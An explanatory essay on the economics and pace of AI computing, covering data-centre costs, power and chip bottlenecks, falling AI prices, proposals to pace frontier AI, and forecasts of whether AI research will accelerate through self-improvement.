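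Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, which use attention. The advantage of transformers grows with scale. If an older method needs C^1.1 units of computing where a newer one needs C, the newer one saves a factor of 4 when C is a million and 16 when C is a trillion. By extrapolating to large models, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of 6,930 times. Someone who trains small models has therefore seen much slower progress than the headline rate, and part of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms depended on companies buying more chips.

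### The floor on predicting text

These studies judge models by how well they predict text, and the error has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. A sentence that begins "She opened the" could continue with "door", "letter" or "window", and no amount of computing can always tell which word the writer chose. In 1951 Shannon estimated that an ideal predictor of English would still face 0.6 to 1.3 bits of uncertainty per letter. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to over 400 training runs, in which the error falls towards 1.69 (in natural-logarithm units per word or part of a word) as models and training data grow. By this formula, their own model Chinchilla had an error of about 1.94, 15 percent above the floor, though a later refit of the same data put the floor at 1.82. But a model close to the floor can still become much more useful. Most symbols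 in a mathematical proof are routine, so learning to get the few difficult ones right hardly changes the average error. A model can also be trained for a goal other than prediction. Even the best possible predictor of human chess moves would often be wrong, because players differ, but chess programs built to win have long played better than any human.

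## What it pays to improve in AI computing

A company that wants more effective compute can buy more chips, wait for better ones or pay people to improve its software. By the stopping rule, it should spend its next dollar on whichever adds most. The value of better FLOP per joule depends on electricity's share of the total cost.

### What a gigawatt of AI costs

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI site drawing 1 gigawatt costs about $41 billion to build. The table converts this to a yearly cost, using rates from Epoch AI's cost model. The yearly cost, including interest, is 24 percent of the purchase price for computing equipment and 13 percent for buildings. The site runs at 71 percent of full power, and its electricity costs 9.2 cents a kilowatt-hour, the average price for American industry in June 2026.

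| Item | Cost to build | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks of AI chips | $23.4 billion | $5.6 billion | 63% |
| Network, storage and other computing equipment | $4.6 billion | $1.1 billion | 12% |
| Building and cooling | $11 billion | $1.4 billion | 16% |
| Substations and grid connection | $2 billion | $0.3 billion | 3% |
| Electricity | | $0.6 billion | 6% |
| Total | $41 billion | $9.0 billion | 100% |

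The table leaves out staff, maintenance and taxes. Epoch AI's own model includes them and gives $8.5 billion a year for a slightly larger site, with electricity at about 7 percent. Construction estimates vary more. The brokerage Bernstein put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at $60 billion to $80 billion. At Huang's prices, electricity would be an even smaller share of the total cost.

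How long the equipment lasts affects the yearly cost far more than how much electricity it uses. In Epoch AI's model, replacing the computing equipment after three years raises the yearly cost to about $13 billion, while keeping it for seven lowers the cost to $7 billion. The increase in the three-year case is more than seven times the site's entire electricity bill.

### A 1-kilowatt chip over five years

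A chip that draws 1 kilowatt continuously for five years uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $4,000 at 9.2 cents each. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) uses purchase orders to put the price of a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips at just under $5 million, or $69,000 per chip, of which about $47,000 is for the chip itself. Halving the chip's energy use would save about $2,000 over five years, or 3 percent of the $69,000.

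Epoch AI estimates that cooling, networks and other equipment bring a site's total power to about 2.5 times the chips' rated power. At that level, electricity costs about $10,000 per chip, so halving the site's electricity use would save $5,000 per chip. A chip that worked twice as fast at the same price and power would save the buyer from needing a second chip, which would cost $69,000 plus electricity.

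Buyers have therefore accepted more expensive chips that do more work per dollar. The price of NVIDIA's leading chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI calculates that the 2022 chip performs 17 times as much computation per dollar.

### The same chip on a site with a power cap

Suppose a site can draw no more than 100 megawatts, and each chip needs 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment. The site can run 40,000 chips. If new equipment does the same work with half the power, the owner can run 80,000.

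The table compares this with a site that can buy unlimited power and needs only 40,000 chips. It assumes that a chip costs $79,000 installed, lasts five years and earns $4 an hour for 80 percent of the year. It excludes interest and extra floor space.

| Effect of halving energy use | Power freely available | Power capped |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Saving on electricity per year | $40 million | none |
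| Extra rental income per year | none | $1,120 million |
| Extra cost of chips per year | none | $630 million |
| Gain per year | $40 million | $490 million |

Under the cap, each kilowatt-hour the new equipment frees is worth $1.12, about 12 times its price. In the earlier model of the stopping rule, a 12-fold rise in the value of energy makes it worth getting about 3.5 times closer to the physical limit.

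This depends on strong demand. If chips earned only $2.25 an hour, the extra 40,000 would bring in just what they cost, and the cap would not hurt the owner.

### Which situation is more common in 2026

The capped case is probably more common for new American sites. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026 that electricity infrastructure had become the binding constraint in many locations, because grid capacity and permits can take several years to secure. Many developers therefore plan to generate their own electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation of this kind. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030. If that is right, most of the planned capacity will come late or not at all.

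Anson Ho and colleagues argue in a December 2025 article, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The cost breakdown supports them in one respect. Tripling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost of a site by only about 13 percent, so a company would rather pay for expensive on-site turbines than leave chips idle. The cap on power is then mostly a delay, and once the company can get turbine power at, say, 25 cents a kilowatt-hour, each kilowatt-hour saved is worth 25 cents rather than $1.12.

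A site also stays below its power cap until it is full of servers. The IEA notes that data centres often start with a larger grid connection than they need and add servers gradually. If chips are scarcer than power, some of that connection stays unused, and the owner gains more by getting extra work from each chip than from each joule.

### Memory, packaging and the cost of factories

Chips were scarce too. Three companies make almost all high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that are the most expensive part of an AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins these stacks to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. The memory shortage developed over about six months, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists packaging, gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as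 bottlenecks.

*The IEA Weighs in* gives waiting times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. Manufacturers are nevertheless expanding cautiously, mostly within existing factories. A turbine maker that builds a new plant needs orders for many years after the present rush, and it cannot be sure of getting them.

Chip factories carry the same risk on a larger scale. A leading factory cost roughly $1 billion in the mid-1990s and now costs $20 billion or more. A machine for printing the finest circuits costs about $200 million, and the newest type costs nearly twice that. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

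Even such a factory, though, adds little to the price of an AI chip, because its cost is spread over many chips. Suppose a $20 billion factory processes 30,000 silicon wafers a month for five years, and each wafer yields 30 large AI chips. The factory costs about $11,000 per wafer, or $370 per chip. Doubling its price would add less than 1 percent to the $47,000 that a buyer pays. Rising factory costs limit how many companies are willing to build, and how fast, long before they make chips unaffordable.

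Chips generally cost much less to make than to use. Epoch AI estimates that four large chip designers spent about $53 billion on components in 2025, including memory and packaging. In the same year, five big technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment, largely for data centres.

### More chips, better chips or better software

In the leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, so total performance rose about 2.5-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, power use 2.0-fold and performance per watt 1.34-fold.

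Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 each year and cost by a factor of 1.9, so a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance as it had the year before. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets accounted for about 70 percent of the growth in performance, and better value for the other 30 percent. Budgets cannot keep growing this fast for long. The same study projects that a leading system will cost $200 billion in June 2030. If the cost kept growing by a factor of 1.9 each year, it would reach about $5 trillion five years later, roughly a sixth of what the American economy now produces in a year.

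A new chip design costs little per chip once sales are large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts supplier Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. If a design cost $1 billion and sales continued at that pace for a year, the design would add about $310 to the cost of each chip. Extra memory, silicon and packaging add a cost to every chip made, which limits how much a designer can improve the chip.

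Designers can still choose how to use the silicon. Epoch AI's index of the capacity to run AI agents counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. One would expect this gap if moving data limits more of the work than arithmetic does.

Software improvements are economically the most similar to error-correcting codes, because a company can copy them to every chip it uses. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, an improvement that saves 1 percent of the computing work is worth almost $400 million a year. A hundred engineers who cost $1 million a year each would pay for themselves by saving about a quarter of 1 percent.

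Running data centres better also adds output without new chips or power. Cawley (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that some data centres use as little as 60 percent of their power for actual AI work, and that failures and restarts take 10 percent. A site that started at 60 percent and eliminated failures and restarts would get a sixth more work from the same power. NVIDIA has an interest in making the problem seem large, but a customer who can't get a bigger grid connection has good reason to check for such losses.

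### How fast prices are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, measures the combined effect of these improvements on the price of using AI. The cost of using the cheapest model that could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

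Hardware prices explain only a small part of this. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, a factor of about 10 remains to be explained by smaller models, better training, more efficient serving and lower profit margins. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall may be lost profit rather than technical progress.

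The 13-fold figure is an average over very different cases. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Real work is also harder to price than test questions, because someone has to check the result and sometimes start again.

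Selling below cost could make prices fall faster than costs, but this effect looks small at Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company's securities filing shows an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 percent of its $17 billion revenue. A subsidy of that size would account for almost none of a 13-fold fall in prices.

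### Whether buyers have reached "good enough"

Buyers of AI have to decide whether a better model is worth its higher price, much as air travellers decide whether a faster flight is worth a higher fare. For AI buyers, the answer depends on the task.

Suppose that whenever a model fails, a person must be paid $60 to redo the work. On a hard task, a $1 model succeeds 50 percent of the time and a $5 model 60 percent, so the expected cost is $31 with the $1 model and $29 with the $5 model. On an easy task, the $1 model succeeds 99 percent of the time and the $5 model 99.5 percent, so the expected cost is $1.60 with the $1 model and $5.30 with the $5 model. The better model is therefore worth buying only for the hard task.

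Total spending suggests that plenty of hard tasks remain. The IEA reports that major providers' active users tripled in a year and their revenue rose fivefold, so revenue per user rose by about two thirds even as the price of any given ability fell sharply. Users are moving to agents, video and long chains of reasoning, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. *The Price of Progress* finds that running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

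Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was 12 times that of the same quarter a year earlier, although growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. The filing also lists about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. These commitments show how much demand the company expects, but they are weaker evidence of how much customers will actually want.

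### What a fall in spending would do

Spending on this scale depends on investors. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital investment by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020, and will for the first time exceed the cash from their operations. The IEA also expects the pace of construction to depend on market sentiment. A sharp fall in investment would affect the wider economy. Van Nieuwerburgh says in a Columbia Business School article that without data centres the United States would "basically be in a recession".

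If budgets stopped growing, the performance of the leading supercomputer would rise about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, so a tenfold increase would take more than 8 years instead of 2.5. Chips might also improve more slowly, since chip sales pay for new designs and factories.

If an owner ran short of customers, slowing down its existing AI chips, as shipowners did with their ships after 2008, would save little. A chip's share of the site's electricity costs only about 23 cents an hour, while Data Gravity calculates a total cost of $2.56 to $2.88 an hour for a well-used chip. The owner would cut prices a long way before switching any chips off, so computing could become very cheap for a few years.

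That would weaken the case for better chips. A new chip costs about $2.25 an hour before electricity, so it would have to replace about 11 old chips to pay for itself through lower power bills alone. Power caps would no longer matter at sites with idle chips. Software that makes existing chips more useful would still be worth buying if it cost little to install.

### Proposals to pace frontier AI

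Restraints can also come from outside the market. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the US government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass these limits only after showing adequate safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

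The Sanders–Casar bill most resembles the American ban on supersonic flight over land, because it would forbid a level of performance. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would instead slow progress. If a new generation of models otherwise takes 12 months, the wait would reduce the pace by 14 to 20 percent, or less if researchers did other useful work in the meantime.

The supersonic ban had little effect on ordinary airlines, which had already found that flying near Mach 1 used too much fuel. Limits on frontier AI would restrict companies much more, because they would apply where companies are increasing their spending fastest. Companies could still make existing models cheaper, much as airlines kept cutting fuel use at speeds below Mach 1.

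Enforcement would also be harder. An aviation authority can measure an aircraft's speed or the pressure of its sonic boom. For AI, OpenAI has suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Restraint by one company achieves little while its rivals continue. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The supersonic ban was similarly limited because it applied only as far as the American coast, so Concorde could still cross the Atlantic.

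Chips are easier to control than models because few companies can make them, and American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. These controls limit China's supply of computing power, but smugglers evade them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

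## Arguments over which pattern AI computing will follow

Some writers expect computing to slow down as aviation did, even if governments impose no new laws or export controls. Others think that physical limits allow decades of growth and that AI will help researchers achieve it. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Cegłowski's airliner parable

In his 2014 Idle Words talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagined a Boeing engineer of 1965 who had lived through the whole history of powered flight and would have expected Moon bases and routine supersonic travel by 2014. He argued that neither happened because each increase in speed cost more than the last, faster aircraft had unexpected drawbacks such as sonic booms, and existing aircraft were good enough.

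Cegłowski thought computing had reached the same point. Intel could probably build a 20-gigahertz processor but never would, because most people had no use for one. They were instead buying phones, which had slower processors and less memory than desktop computers but fitted in a pocket. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

He was right about clock speed. Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 4.4 gigahertz in 2014 and 6.2 in 2024, a gain of about 3.5 percent a year.

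Cegłowski was wrong about the demand for computing. He was talking about the web and personal devices, and many people do keep a phone for years because it is fast enough, but AI gave buyers a new reason to want computing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Even Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter amounts to 4.7-fold a year.

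The parable also depends on which quantities are compared. Airliner speed corresponds roughly to clock speed, and both stopped rising because higher speeds needed too much energy. Total computing is more like total air travel, which kept growing. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and more than 4 billion in 2019.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University, argued in 2018 that faster computing is valuable for several reasons besides saving time. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's weather is valuable if it takes an hour to calculate but worthless if it takes two days. Sandberg concluded that processing was far from its physical speed limit, whereas communication had already reached its limit. Light takes 19 milliseconds to travel the 5,570 kilometres from London to New York in a vacuum and 27 in ordinary glass fibre, so a better cable could cut that delay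 by only about a third. Faster chips therefore help least with work that has to wait for distant machines or for people.

### Whether ceilings elsewhere hold back computing

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, argued in 2022 that growth depends on a great many tools at once and that many of them have little room left for improvement. He quotes the physicist Tom Murphy, who says that motors, pumps, battery charging, hydroelectric power and power lines often work at around 90 percent efficiency. He also takes from the economist Robert Gordon the idea that many of the great inventions of 1870 to 1970 can happen only once. Messages, for instance, can't speed up again as much as they did when the telegraph replaced the ship. Vinding adds that world economic growth fell from more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s, although computers had long been far better than people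 at calculation.

Whether a limit on motors or pumps holds back computing depends on how the parts combine. Suppose power lines deliver 95 percent of their electricity to a data centre, and the cooling system leaves 80 percent of that for the chips. Chips that do ten times as much work per joule still make the whole system ten times as efficient, even with no improvement in the lines or cooling. But when one step has to wait for another, the times add up. If a data centre takes one year to design and then four years to get a gas turbine, AI that designs it in a day shortens the project only from five years to four.

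Vinding's argument is therefore weak when applied to operations per joule but stronger when applied to how quickly companies can build, because long waits for turbines, transformers and memory slow them down.

The argument also led to a correct forecast about spending. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser calculated in 2022 that if the cost of the largest training runs kept growing at its past rate, it would exceed US GDP after about 2026. Vinding inferred that this growth would have to slow, and it did. Five of the largest American technology companies will together invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which is less than 3 percent of GDP. But Vinding also suggested in 2023 that growth in AI might already be at or past its peak, and the evidence from 2026 is against that.

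### Dettmers's two years and Fu's reply

Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for his work on low-precision arithmetic, gave a more precise forecast in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He starts from the point that moving data takes much more time and energy than arithmetic, and notes that memory now takes up most of a chip's area.

Dettmers holds that AI chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Manufacturers then added 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers, each of which gives a gain only once. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. He concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" left, because each equal step in AI performance needs several times as much computing as the last and better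 chips no longer make up the difference.

These features came too early to fit his account. NVIDIA's P100 had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and its V100 added tensor cores in 2017. None of these can explain why the B200 of 2024 performs 5.4 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the V100.

The evidence from prices is more mixed. An H100 at $34,000 provided about 29 billion 16-bit operations a second per dollar. Data Gravity's 2026 price of about $47,000 per chip gives 49 billion if the chip is a B200 and 85 billion if it is a Rubin. Performance per dollar has therefore grown by between 14 and 31 percent a year since 2022. It did not peak in 2018, but Dettmers is right that it now grows too slowly to sustain the recent pace of scaling, most of which comes from larger budgets.

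Dan Fu replied within days. Fu leads the team that writes low-level programs for AI chips at Together AI, a cloud computing company. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the reply as saying that AI companies leave most of their chips' capacity unused. Leading training runs often reach only about 20 percent of the chips' maximum speed, and finished models often run at less than 10 percent. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older chips, so the effect of the newest ones was still to come.

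Full use of the chips would make training five times as fast, equal to nearly five years of 40 percent annual gains in chip efficiency. But that improvement, too, would come only once. When running models, chips lose much of their capacity waiting for memory, the problem Dettmers describes, and better software can remove only part of that loss. Together AI also sells computing services that depend on such software, so it has an interest in the argument.

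By December 2026, one of the two years had passed without a plateau. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They found that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The second year runs until the end of 2027, so the plateau could still occur within the predicted period.

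### Distant limits and harder ideas

Forethought reaches almost the opposite conclusion by considering only what physics allows. Its note describes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips and, with the help of robots, builds more of them. The note estimates how far software, chip efficiency and chip production could each improve. For production, it estimates that AI chips' share of the world's electricity, now 0.1 to 0.3 percent, could perhaps grow 100-fold, and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5 orders of magnitude.

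Most of that factor would require covering a large part of the planet with solar panels. Forethought says it leaves out human constraints, and that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit. Physics would also allow much faster airliners than those in service, so the distance to a limit shows only that growth is possible.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives reasons to expect an early slowdown. The hypothesis is that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad, a philosopher, compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. The research needed to sustain Moore's law grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than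 one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so AI systems doing research will face it too.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the process becomes only ten times as fast. Dettmers reports that a blog post that used to take him days now takes about three hours, one for dictating and two for checking and editing. AI agents turn the dictation into a draft in ten minutes, so even infinitely fast agents would save him only those ten minutes. He also spent more than 100 hours building an email system with agents, but Gmail was faster because he still had to read and correct the agents' drafts.

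Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker, because a gain that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. He notes that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting, and Dettmers makes a similar claim about progress in general. In chess, however, every 400 points of rating multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, and users may care more about the odds than the rating.

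### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Products in the older fields, such as turbines, could do little of the research needed to improve them. But AI models can write code, run experiments and suggest changes to their own training methods.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the effect. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

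Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analytical choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests.

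METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. This counts against the view that better software can contribute little more. It also suggests that Fu's newest chips were not the main reason for the acceleration.

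Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Most of the measured tasks also had clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

### Why twice the progress takes about ten times the labour

Doubling the pace takes far more than twice the research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study.

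For example, at the growth rates given in earlier sections, better algorithms multiplied effective compute by about 2.8 a year (0.45 orders of magnitude) and larger computers multiplied it by about 2.5 (0.40). Together they added 0.85 orders of magnitude a year. If computers keep growing at the old rate, doubling the total to 1.7 requires algorithms to contribute 1.3, or 2.9 times as much as before.

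Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. If the computing available for experiments grows no faster than before, making discoveries 2.9 times as fast requires about 8 times as much labour (2.9²). She gets a range of 4 to 9 times for this step and raises the final figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

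Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. In a trial that METR ran in 2025 with much weaker models, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by 19 percent.

Most of the loss in Cotra's calculation comes from bottlenecks, because progress depends on more than labour. The growing difficulty of finding ideas adds relatively little to the loss so far. The high labour requirement need not stop a company if an AI researcher costs much less than a human one.

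In the earlier model of the stopping rule, cheaper research lowers the one-off design cost but not the cost of each use. With 1 million uses, cutting the design cost to a tenth lowers the best gap for the code from 1.1 to 1.03, but for the aircraft engine only from 2.05 to about 2.0. AI researchers should therefore find it easier to bring software close to its limit than chips, unless they also find cheaper ways to make the silicon, memory and packaging that every chip needs.

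### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cotra writes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.

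Whether this happens depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose a better algorithm halves the computing a model needs, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress will accelerate if the next halving takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slow down if it takes more. For example, the next halving will take three quarters as long as the last if it needs 1.5 times as much work, and 1.5 times as long if it needs three times as much.

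The need for experiments lowers that threshold. Under Cotra's assumption, doubling the number of researchers without adding computing for experiments makes discovery only 1.4 times as fast, so progress accelerates only if each halving takes less than 1.4 times as much work as the last. But better models may also be better researchers, which would raise the threshold again.

The public evidence from Anthropic covers only one company over one year, which is not enough to determine which pattern AI research is following. Thorstad had already objected to an earlier argument for self-improving AI for a similar reason, because it used a single moment of rapid progress to predict many rounds of it.

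Faster research would also use up the remaining room for improvement sooner. Forethought estimates a gap of 5 orders of magnitude between training algorithms and the human brain. Progress at 0.45 orders of magnitude a year would close that gap in 11 years, and progress 2.9 times as fast would close it in less than four. Rapid progress therefore doesn't show that a limit is far away. Error-correcting codes, for example, improved fastest just before they reached their limit.
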